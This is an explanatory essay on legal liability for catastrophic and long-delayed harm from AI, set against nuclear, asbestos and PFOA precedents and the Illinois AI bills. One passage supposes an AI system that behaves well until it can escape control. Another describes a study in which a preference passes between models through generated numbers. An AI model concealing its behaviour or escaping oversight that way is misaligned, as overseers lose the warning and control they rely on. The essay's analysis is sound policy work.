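Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, two American law professors, proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for harm to outsiders in proportion to their holdings, even beyond what they had invested. An investor with 1% of a company that owed $100 billion would owe $1 billion. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, had a similar proportional rule until 1931. Critics reply that courts would have to pursue thousands of investors, many of them abroad, and that shares would end up with people who have no assets to seize.

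### Insurance without a loss record

Insurers could supply the money that the company lacks, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough cover. In the model, a company that spends $109 million on precaution would have to pay about $227 million for $10 billion of cover at a fair price. Without insurance, its expected payments to victims would be only about $45 million, so most of the premium would protect other people.

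Governments can require companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Shavell showed that this restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. Such an insurer would charge the company $227 million if it spent $109 million on precautions, and about $49 million if it spent $185 million. The company would choose to spend the extra $77 million because doing so would save it $178 million in premiums.

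If the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same price. Compulsory insurance would then pay the victims, but a fully insured company would stand to lose only its own $200 million. In the model it would spend nothing on precaution, and the chance of an accident would rise from 2.3% to 20%.

Insurers have meanwhile been withdrawing cover for some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators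 for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

These clauses mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Developers negotiate their own cover and have trouble getting much of it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover, though one of its sources said that figure was too high. Cover of $300 million would pay for 3% of the harm in the $10 billion example. Anthropic has warned its investors about insurers' limited capacity.

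Insurers price car and home insurance using long records of past claims. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and a few quiet years would not provide one. An insurer covering 100 model releases, each with a 2.3% chance of disaster, would still see no disasters about one time in ten. If the chance were 0.5%, it would see none about six times in ten. A clean record would be only weak evidence that developers were careful, and the models would have changed in the meantime. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from all customers cover the few who make claims, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

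Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI sees the lack of data as a reason to make insurance compulsory, because that would push insurers to find out what the risks realistically are, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). Insurers could inspect developers and set conditions, as they do with factories. The argument depends on whether they could judge the risks well enough to charge developers different prices, because insurance at a flat price makes accidents more likely.

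### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

Congress gradually replaced the government's money with the industry's. Since January 2024, each large nuclear plant site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary, in annual instalments of up to about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although the Act commits Congress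 to consider further compensation. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid roughly $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to PPC Land. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

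Economists have long argued about whether the cap is a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion would fall outside the two layers. At odds of one in a million per reactor each year, the cap would be worth $84,000 a year to an operator that could otherwise pay in full. At one in 10,000, it would be worth $8.4 million. Published estimates also vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected this to about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office used about $600,000 in 2008. The answer depends on the probability of an event that has hardly ever happened, even in an industry with decades of operating data.

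Few operators could pay $100 billion, so the Act probably makes more money available to victims than ordinary law would. Its weakness as a deterrent is that the operator responsible for an accident pays no more per reactor into the shared layer than any other operator. Operators have other reasons to be careful. They would lose the reactor in a serious accident, and cleaning up the one at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Federal inspectors can also shut them down. Their competitors have a stake in their conduct too, and after the 1979 accident the industry set up an institute to inspect its own members' plants.

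An AI version would lack some of this. If someone used a model to build a weapon, the developer's data centres would still be running. The pool would also have few members. If there were five, each would have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Politico that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but do not have one for AI. PPC Land reports his view that a government which covered the largest AI risks without that kind of regulation would in effect be giving up on reducing them.

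### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. Courts cannot collect after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued. Weil would therefore have them award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when the same kind of carelessness causes a smaller accident. The added payment would account for the larger harm that the company risked.

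Suppose a release carries a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and the company could pay only $2 billion of it. No court could recover the other $98 billion, which amounts to an expected loss of $98 million per release. If one in five such releases causes a small accident of the same type, the court would add $98 million ÷ 0.2, or $490 million, to the compensation for that accident. Averaged over many releases, the company would then pay for the full risk. This gives it a reason to take precautions that make both the small accident and the catastrophe less likely, and gives an insurer a reason to check that it does.

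If only one in 50 releases caused a small accident, the extra payment would have to be $4.9 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The method therefore works best for dangers that cause many small accidents before a large one. If an AI system helps someone steal $20 million, the theft may be a useful warning of bigger ones. But an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control would give no warning, and a disaster with a pathogen might be the first accident of its kind.

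American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional. If the small accident in the example did $20 million of harm, the proposed award would be about 25 times the compensation. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people who are not part of the case, and the proposed award would be for harm that nobody has suffered yet. Legislatures could avoid some of these difficulties by setting the payment in a statute.

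A jury would still have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe after hearing experts from each side disagree. A rough estimate could do a lot of good, for the same reason that a rough tax would, but the jury's might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Companies would also have a stronger motive to hide small accidents, since each might cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Any such scheme would need strict reporting rules.

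### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers considered a move in the opposite direction in 2026. Senate Bill (SB) 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing, had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it. The harm also had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

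To qualify for the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a transparency report on each model. The protocol had to cover matters such as testing and security, but the bill set no minimum standards for them. A developer could skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also comply by signing up to the EU's requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, provided it had a similar protocol. The law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

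OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois have the technology, and a member of its policy team testified against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill, with its head of state government relations calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to *Fortune* (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

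Munis also asked two law professors about the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind, so a victim need not show fault. Weil said that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. The requirement would add little, because California and New York had already passed laws that make large developers publish safety documents.

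Under the bill's thresholds, a developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of damage could have owed all of it, while one whose carelessness led to $1.1 billion could have owed nothing. The developer's lawyers would have had a reason to argue that the disaster was bigger than the victims claimed. In the precaution model, the bill removes the $2 billion of claims, so the company considers only its own loss of $200 million, which is too little to justify spending on any precaution. The company would have no financial reason to do more than follow its protocol and avoid a finding of recklessness.

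Under SB 3444, classification would have changed the company's incentive, because harm above a certain size would have fallen into a legal category that the company does not pay for. Lawsuits over such harm would no longer have belonged in the company's risk register, and the harm would have remained only on a societal list. The bill's supporters could argue that victims of a weapon made with AI help would struggle to win a negligence case anyway, and that developers need some relief because they keep only a small part of the benefits of AI. But relief that applies only to disasters gives the largest benefit to developers of the most dangerous models.

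Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents, hire an outside auditor every year and refrain from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable for severe harm to children, but the text as introduced required plans and reports, set civil penalties, and gave families no new right to sue.

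Neither bill became law. State senator Bill Cunningham, who sponsored SB 3444, told Politico in April that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief", according to PPC Land. The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 also stalled, but its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had a successor bill, SB 315. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

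SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leaves liability and victims' rights to sue unchanged. It keeps SB 3261's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company caused $10 billion of harm to others, a $3 million fine would be 0.03% of that, so the fines can hardly make up for what a bankrupt company could not pay.

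The audits may matter more, because an insurer could use them to charge careful developers less. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must publish a redacted version of each report, and an insurer could ask for the full version as a condition of cover. But the auditors check whether a developer meets the law's requirements and has adequate internal controls, which is not quite the same as estimating how likely its models are to cause a disaster.

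### When the owners would be among the victims

Some AI researchers worry about disasters that would kill most or all of humanity, including the people who own and run AI companies. Limited liability cannot protect owners from that, so one might expect the judgment-proof problem to disappear at this scale.

Executives who count their own deaths as a loss, but not everyone else's, will still spend too little to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose ten executives decide how much a company spends on precaution, and each values their own life at $100 million. That adds $1 billion to the $2.2 billion the company already stands to lose, and raises its spending in the model from $109 million to about $127 million. If society valued each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, it would want to spend about $860 million. The real gap may be smaller, because executives also care about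 their families and other people, and most would presumably pay far more than $100 million to stay alive.

Fear of death also deters only people who believe in the danger. Executives can easily imagine bankruptcy because it has happened to other companies, but one who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million will behave much like one who has never considered it. People whose fortunes depend on a technology may be inclined to think it is safe. Those who do take the danger seriously may reason that a rival would build the same system anyway, so holding back would mean giving up the rewards without saving their lives. Success could make them extraordinarily rich, with no legal cap on their gains, while bankruptcy limits their losses.

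Criminal law can punish people who have no money left, and it can imprison executives themselves. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and any punishment requires a state that still functions after the disaster. For the very largest disasters, only legal tools that apply beforehand can work, such as licences, inspections and bans. SB 3261 banned developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. SB 315 omits the ban and instead lets the attorney general fine a developer that fails to follow the framework it wrote for itself.

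## Harm that appears years after the decision

Even a company that could pay for all the harm it causes has little financial reason to prevent harm that takes decades to appear. Taking less care saves it money immediately, and a bill due in 25 years counts for little. By then, the company may have closed, sold its assets or transferred the liability.

### What delay does to a liability

Companies compare present and future money by discounting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a company treats $1.10 due next year as equal to $1 now, because it expects to earn 10% on its investments. At that rate, damages of $1 billion due in 25 years are worth $1 billion ÷ 1.1^25, or about $92 million, today. Governments often use lower rates when they weigh harm to future people. At 2%, the same damages are worth about $610 million.

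| Years until payment | Value today at 10% ($m) | Value today at 2% ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 621 | 906 |
| 10 | 386 | 820 |
| 25 | 92 | 610 |
| 40 | 22 | 453 |

The company may also never have to pay. If there is a 30% chance that victims will sue successfully while the company is still solvent, the $92 million falls to about $28 million, or 2.8% of the harm.

In the precaution model used earlier, an accident costs the company $200 million and outsiders $10 billion. Suppose the company's loss is immediate but the harm to outsiders appears 25 years later. At a 2% discount rate, the best amount for society to spend on precaution is about $161 million, which leaves a 0.8% chance of an accident. A company that discounts at 10% and expects to pay for the outsiders' harm in full spends about $75 million, which leaves a 4.5% chance. If it expects only a 30% chance of having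 to pay, it spends about $32 million, which leaves a 10.5% chance.

The size of the gap depends on the discount rates and on inflation. American agencies have long used 3% and 7% to judge regulations, and at 7% the $1 billion is worth $184 million, only twice the company's figure. If prices rise by 2% a year and the award rises with them, the company would owe $1.64 billion, which is worth about $151 million today at its 10% rate.

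Discounting can be legitimate, because a company could invest $92 million now, earn 10% a year and have the full $1 billion ready for its victims. But the law doesn't generally require this, and shareholders may have received the money as dividends long before anyone falls ill. Money is also a poor substitute for health, so even a fully compensated victim may wish the company had spent more on precaution.

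A risk manager could therefore correctly enter $28 million on the company's list and $1 billion on a list of harms to society. The figures differ because the company would pay only years later and might escape payment, and merging the lists would not change that. Keeping separate lists would make the problem worse if the company's list covered only the next five years and so left out the $28 million. In the model, the company would then spend nothing, and the chance of an accident would rise from 10.5% to 20%.

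Managers may plan for a shorter period than their company does. A manager who expects to change jobs in four years sees the cost of precautions in every annual budget but will probably have left before any lawsuit.

### Legal rules for late claims

A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, often two or three years. If it starts at exposure, a worker who breathed in asbestos in 1950 and fell ill in 1980 loses the right to sue before having any reason to sue. Most American states therefore adopted a discovery rule, under which the period starts when victims learn of their injury, or reasonably should have. New York kept counting from exposure for toxic substances until 1986, when its legislature changed the law and gave some people whose time had run out, including asbestos victims, another year to sue.

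The discovery rule can leave a company open to claims indefinitely, even after its witnesses have died and its records have disappeared. Many legislatures have responded with statutes of repose, which set a final deadline, usually counted from the company's own last act, such as selling the product. CTS, an electronics manufacturer, sold a contaminated site in North Carolina in 1987. Residents learned only in 2009 that their well water was contaminated. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that a federal law extending the time limits for pollution victims did not override the state's ten-year deadline, so the residents' right to sue had expired before they learned of the contamination.

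Delay also destroys evidence of who made the product. Doctors once gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and most of the daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the mother took. A company with 10% of sales would pay 10% of each daughter's damages, so over many cases its total payments would roughly match the harm its own pills had caused.

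Few other states have followed California. The rule, known as market-share liability, suits products that are almost identical, as DES pills were. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to asbestos, because some asbestos products release far more fibre than others.

Owners can also close the company before the harm appears. Hansmann and Kraakman explain how in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, which proposed making shareholders pay for harm to outsiders. State law commonly lets victims pursue a dissolved company's shareholders for only three to five years, and only for what the shareholders received from it. Buyers can inherit some claims through successor liability. In some states, a buyer that continues the product line becomes liable for injuries from products the seller had already sold. An owner can avoid passing on these claims by selling the machines, land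 and patents separately, which costs the owner little if the company is worth no more as a going concern than in pieces.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

If companies respond to these incentives, hazardous work should move into small companies with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* by studying how many small companies entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. They argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off work with latent dangers. They found that small companies multiplied faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere, and attributed a roughly 20% rise in the number of small corporations in the US economy to companies evading liability.

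Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern when companies faced claims over workers' exposure to hazardous materials. Those companies were more likely to leave stages of production to others, and small firms in the industry produced more.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 20% figure. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not separate subsidiaries of large companies from independent businesses, although the two differ greatly in who controls the danger. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety across most of the economy in the early 1970s, and companies may have split up to reduce that burden instead.

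Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared pollution releases across American states with different liability laws. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they had specialised in riskier processes, though there were not necessarily more of these firms. The paper also found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall, so evasion seems to have reduced the law's effect without eliminating it.

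Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, describes oil companies doing the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, many states allowed unlimited liability for spills. The big oil companies then carried more of their crude oil in American waters themselves, though commentators had expected them to leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

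Brooks explains this with an example in which a large company can hire a small contractor for work where an accident would do 1,000 of damage, of which the contractor could pay only 500. If the contractor does the work, it takes little care, and the two companies together can expect to earn 86. If the large company does the work carefully itself, they can expect to earn 79, so it hires the contractor. But courts sometimes make the large company pay what the contractor can't. If the chance of this is above 70%, the large company does better doing the work itself. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%, so higher liability can make companies keep dangerous work in-house. An oil spill is visible on the first day and easy to trace to a ship, but when harm takes 30 years to appear, the contractor has time to disappear and the large company's role is harder to prove.

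Some companies respond to liability that emerges years later by growing. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been handling substances newly identified as carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with plenty of cash. The buyers' share prices usually fell when the purchases were announced, which suggests that managers were protecting their jobs more than their shareholders' money. Future victims might still benefit, because a larger company is more likely to survive to pay them.

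### Johns-Manville and asbestos

Managers at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer of asbestos, knew by the 1930s that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs. In 1935 the company's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, agreed with the head of another asbestos company that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. In 1949 a company doctor found early signs of the disease in X-rays of workers at a Canadian mine, and advised against telling the men while they could still work. The company began putting warning labels on its insulation in 1964.

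For decades asbestos seemed to be a minor financial risk to Johns-Manville. Workers' compensation schemes limited what its own employees could claim, and few of the people who installed its insulation knew they had a claim. That changed in 1973, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn an insulation worker. By August 1982 Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 lawsuits.

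Johns-Manville had not recorded a liability for people who had yet to sue. American accounting rules required one only if a loss was probable and the company could reasonably estimate it. A study it commissioned then forecast tens of thousands of further claims, which provided an estimate. Johns-Manville said it would have to record $1.9 billion, more than its net worth of about $1.1 billion. It filed for bankruptcy, although its business was still sound.

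Asbestos harmed insulators, shipyard workers and miners, along with relatives who had washed their dusty clothes. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so many future victims were still healthy in 1982. The bankruptcy judge appointed a lawyer to represent them. Under the resulting plan, a trust took over the company's asbestos liabilities and received cash, a share of the company's future profits and at least half of its stock. In return, victims could sue only the trust.

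The trust began paying claims in 1988 and ran short of cash within about two years. After a reorganisation, it paid claimants 10% of the value it assigned to their claims, and from 2001 only 5%, or $10,000 on a claim valued at $200,000. The old shareholders lost most of their stake, but they were not necessarily the people who had earned dividends from asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. In 2001 Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group, bought the company, which still makes insulation under the name Johns Manville.

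A better risk register probably wouldn't have changed the company's decisions in the 1940s. No court had yet made an asbestos manufacturer compensate its customers' workers, so an honest estimate of the company's own liability would have been small. An estimate of the full harm to those workers would have been much larger, but managers who were willing to hide X-ray results from sick men might have ignored that too.

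### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical did not break down in nature and built up in the body. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported eye and nostril defects in unborn rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers. Two of the babies had defects in the same places. The company moved female staff out of the PFOA unit, but did not alert public authorities or the plant's neighbours.

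In 1984 DuPont employees found PFOA in tap water they had collected from the surrounding area. Executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, installing equipment to burn the waste, and carrying on. The equipment would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

DuPont's own risks did include harm to neighbours, and insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". Shapira and Zingales estimate the 1984 value of the penalties that DuPont eventually paid, mainly about $470 million in 2005 (including a health study and medical monitoring) and $670 million in 2017. Discounting these payments at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, gives about $100 million. The equipment would have cost $18.8 million over its life in 1984 money. On these figures, it was worth buying only if executives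 saw more than a 19% chance that the company would have to pay.

The result depends heavily on timing. The article equates $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, but that is true only because much of the money was due in 2005. The table uses the article's discount rate throughout:

| When DuPont pays | Value in 1984 ($m) | Chance of detection above which the equipment pays |
|---|---|---|
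| $1 billion, all in 2017 | 46 | 41% |
| Actual dates | 100 | 19% |
| Ten years earlier | 255 | 7.4% |
| Twenty years earlier | 650 | 2.9% |

The $746 million and 2.5% that Shapira and Zingales give for the last row do not match their discount rate. Executives who were certain of detection should still have bought the equipment, so delay alone did not make pollution profitable. They also had to believe that the company would probably escape detection.

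Shapira and Zingales argue that in 1984 the chance of these payments looked well below 19%, because they depended on four unlikely events. The farmers who first sued found a lawyer from a firm that normally defended chemical companies. Early corporate email preserved remarks that DuPont's lawyers would not have put in writing in later years. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers then used settlement money for a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

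That calculation probably understates DuPont's risk. It covers only one route to a payout, and another lawyer, a regulator or an employee might have exposed the company in some other way. An employee of 3M did report concerns to the regulator, and 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA. The estimate of the penalties also omits the $1.185 billion that DuPont and two related companies agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers over a wider family of chemicals. Adding that sum would lower the turning point from 19% to about 14%. No document shows what odds the executives had in mind, or that they made such a calculation. The record of the 1984 meeting even describes a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though it omits important findings.

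The people who drank the water bore the harm. By 2012, 3,500 of about 70,000 had one of six diseases linked to PFOA, though some would have fallen ill anyway. Shapira and Zingales put the cost of the extra illness at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only those diseases and ignoring damage to nature. A $100 million penalty would have been only 27% of that, even if the company had been certain to pay it. With a 6% chance of detection, the company's cost share, the fraction of the harm it could expect to pay for, was less than 2%.

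DuPont separated its PFOA business into a new company, Chemours, in July 2015, a few months before it lost the first trial. DuPont and Chemours each paid half of the 2017 settlement. In 2019 Chemours sued, alleging that DuPont, when planning the split, had estimated the maximum cost of those cases at $128 million, less than a fifth of what they cost. The companies later agreed to share future costs. By the time the news broke, the people who had made the decisions in the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in press coverage.

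DuPont treated employees and neighbours differently. It had set very low exposure limits for staff, and in 1984 its executives heard assurances that staff were within them. The memo about the meeting contains no discussion of a safe level for the community. Classification could explain this, if managers thought of the workforce as the company's responsibility and the water supply as someone else's. Cost could equally explain it, because a company doctor can link a worker's illness to the plant much sooner than a neighbour can. The documents don't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that listing the legal risk was not enough, since DuPont had put PFOA at the top of its list.

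### Moving the claims into another company

A newer method combines a spin-off with bankruptcy. Texas law lets a company split into two and choose which gets the assets and which gets the lawsuits. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which usually pauses the claims while the other company keeps operating. Lawyers call this the "Texas two-step". Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building materials company, used it for its asbestos claims in 2017.

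Johnson & Johnson tried this in 2021, when it faced about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer and put a new subsidiary into bankruptcy to handle them. A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent and so wasn't in financial distress. Judges rejected two further attempts, the latest in March 2025. Even a failed attempt delays payment, which benefits a company that discounts future payments at 10%.

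Supporters say that a bankruptcy trust treats victims more equally than juries do and reserves money for people who haven't fallen ill yet. Lawsuits tend to pay whoever sues first. But a solvent parent company can use the procedure to bargain over how much it will contribute, while companies like Johns-Manville have had to give up most of their ownership.

### Making delay cost more

Courts could cancel the advantage of delay by adding interest to damages. If the company in the first example had to pay 10% compound interest for 25 years, its $1 billion debt would grow to $10.8 billion, which is worth $1 billion today. Shapira and Zingales note that most courts award simple interest, if any. At 10% a year, simple interest would bring the debt to $3.5 billion, worth about $323 million today. A debt of $10.8 billion could also bankrupt the company, in which case much of the interest would have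 no deterrent effect.

Like punitive damages, heavier penalties give the company more reason to hide what it knows. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". That year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had not disclosed. It received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

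Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on getting information out early. They propose paying whistleblowers in pollution cases, as American law already does for fraud against the government, where an informant can receive 15% of the penalty. They also want courts to order companies to pay for research into the risks they create. West Virginia's medical monitoring rule worked similarly. It let people sue before they could prove they were ill, and it led to the health study that established the harm.

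### Which AI harms could be latent

Doctors who rely on AI may lose skills, and their patients may not suffer the consequences for years. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before the tool was introduced, and in about 22% when they worked without it after getting used to it. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall. A missed growth can take ten years to become cancer, and the patient would have no reason to blame software that was switched off during the colonoscopy.

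Some harm to children may also take years to appear. Families have already sued over suicides that they link to chatbots, and those deaths were visible at once. Slower effects on learning, friendship or emotional development might show up only when young users reach adulthood. Nobody knows yet whether these effects will be large or small, harmful or beneficial.

Developers often train new models partly on text that older ones produced, which could also pass flaws from one model to the next. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained another model on the numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, though the lists contained no mention of them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or nearly the same base model. A more serious flaw that spread this way could outlast the model it came from,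 and investigators might look for its cause in the wrong place.

A person who falls ill in 2045 would need evidence about a model from 2026. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would let experts test it again. Experts would also need to know which version the company was running on a given date, what hidden instructions it gave the model, what its tests had found and how it decided to respond. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise is useful, but a company can go bankrupt while victims still need evidence and money from it, as Johns-Manville did.

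Conversations are harder to keep. A record of what a chatbot told a child over five years might be the best evidence of harm, but most families would want it deleted, and privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A developer could let users download their own records, or pay independent researchers to follow a group of volunteers for years. The developer would learn about slow harm earlier from such a study, but the findings could bring lawsuits forward, so a company that cares only about money has the same reason to avoid the study as DuPont did.

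### The European cut-off of 25 years

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and may give some people harmed by AI longer to claim. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws. Strict ("no-fault") liability will apply to software, including software built into other products, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists AI systems and software that customers use online among the products covered. The law does not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially.

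Victims have three years to sue after becoming aware of the damage, with a final cut-off ten years after the company put the product on the market. The cut-off becomes 25 years when medical evidence shows that the symptoms of an injury are slow to emerge, according to the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products*. Someone injured by a model released in 2027 could therefore lose the right to sue in 2037, or in 2052 if the injury is latent.

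The longer limit would have expired before many asbestos victims developed cancer, which took up to 50 years to appear. The limit also applies only to personal injury. The directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury, so a lasting disorder caused by a chatbot could qualify. A worker who loses a skill, or a child who learns less than they otherwise would have, probably couldn't claim.

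The directive gives companies a reason to keep records. According to *New directive on liability for defective products*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume that a product is defective if it does not meet safety requirements, and that the defect caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes such damage. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal commentary, advises companies to plan their insurance and document retention around the 25-year limit. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for only ten years, and automatic logs for only six months unless another law requires longer.

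Companies can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they released the product. Countries can disallow this defence. The defence is reasonable for a developer that tested thoroughly, and it depends on the general state of scientific knowledge, not on what the company chose to find out. But when developers hold most of the information about a new technology, their decisions about what to study influence the state of scientific knowledge.

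### Where the comparison with asbestos and PFOA fails

Johns-Manville and DuPont had evidence that their substances were toxic and kept it from the people who were exposed. AI developers may have no comparable evidence of slow harm, because there may be none to find. The two cases are a warning that a company may hide a late, expensive danger when it discovers one, but they are not evidence of how likely such a danger is in AI.

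Outsiders can also study AI more easily than they could study PFOA. Neighbours of the West Virginia plant had never heard of the chemical, but researchers can test a public chatbot on the day of its release, and hundreds of millions of people know they are using one. This should shorten the delay in noticing harm to users. It helps less with models that a company uses only internally, and with harm to people who never used the system, such as the patients of a doctor who has lost a skill by relying on it.

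AI harms, however, may be harder to prove than harms from asbestos or PFOA. Mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, and a blood test can detect PFOA. No comparable test can separate a chatbot's effect on a teenager from the effects of a phone, school and family. A longer time limit for suing is of little use to victims who cannot trace the harm to its cause.

AI developers may also discount the future more steeply than the old chemical companies did. Investors in young, risky businesses often want returns of 20% a year or more, and at that rate the $1 billion due in 25 years is worth about $10 million today. Executives who expect AI to transform the economy within ten years may give even less weight to a lawsuit in 2051.

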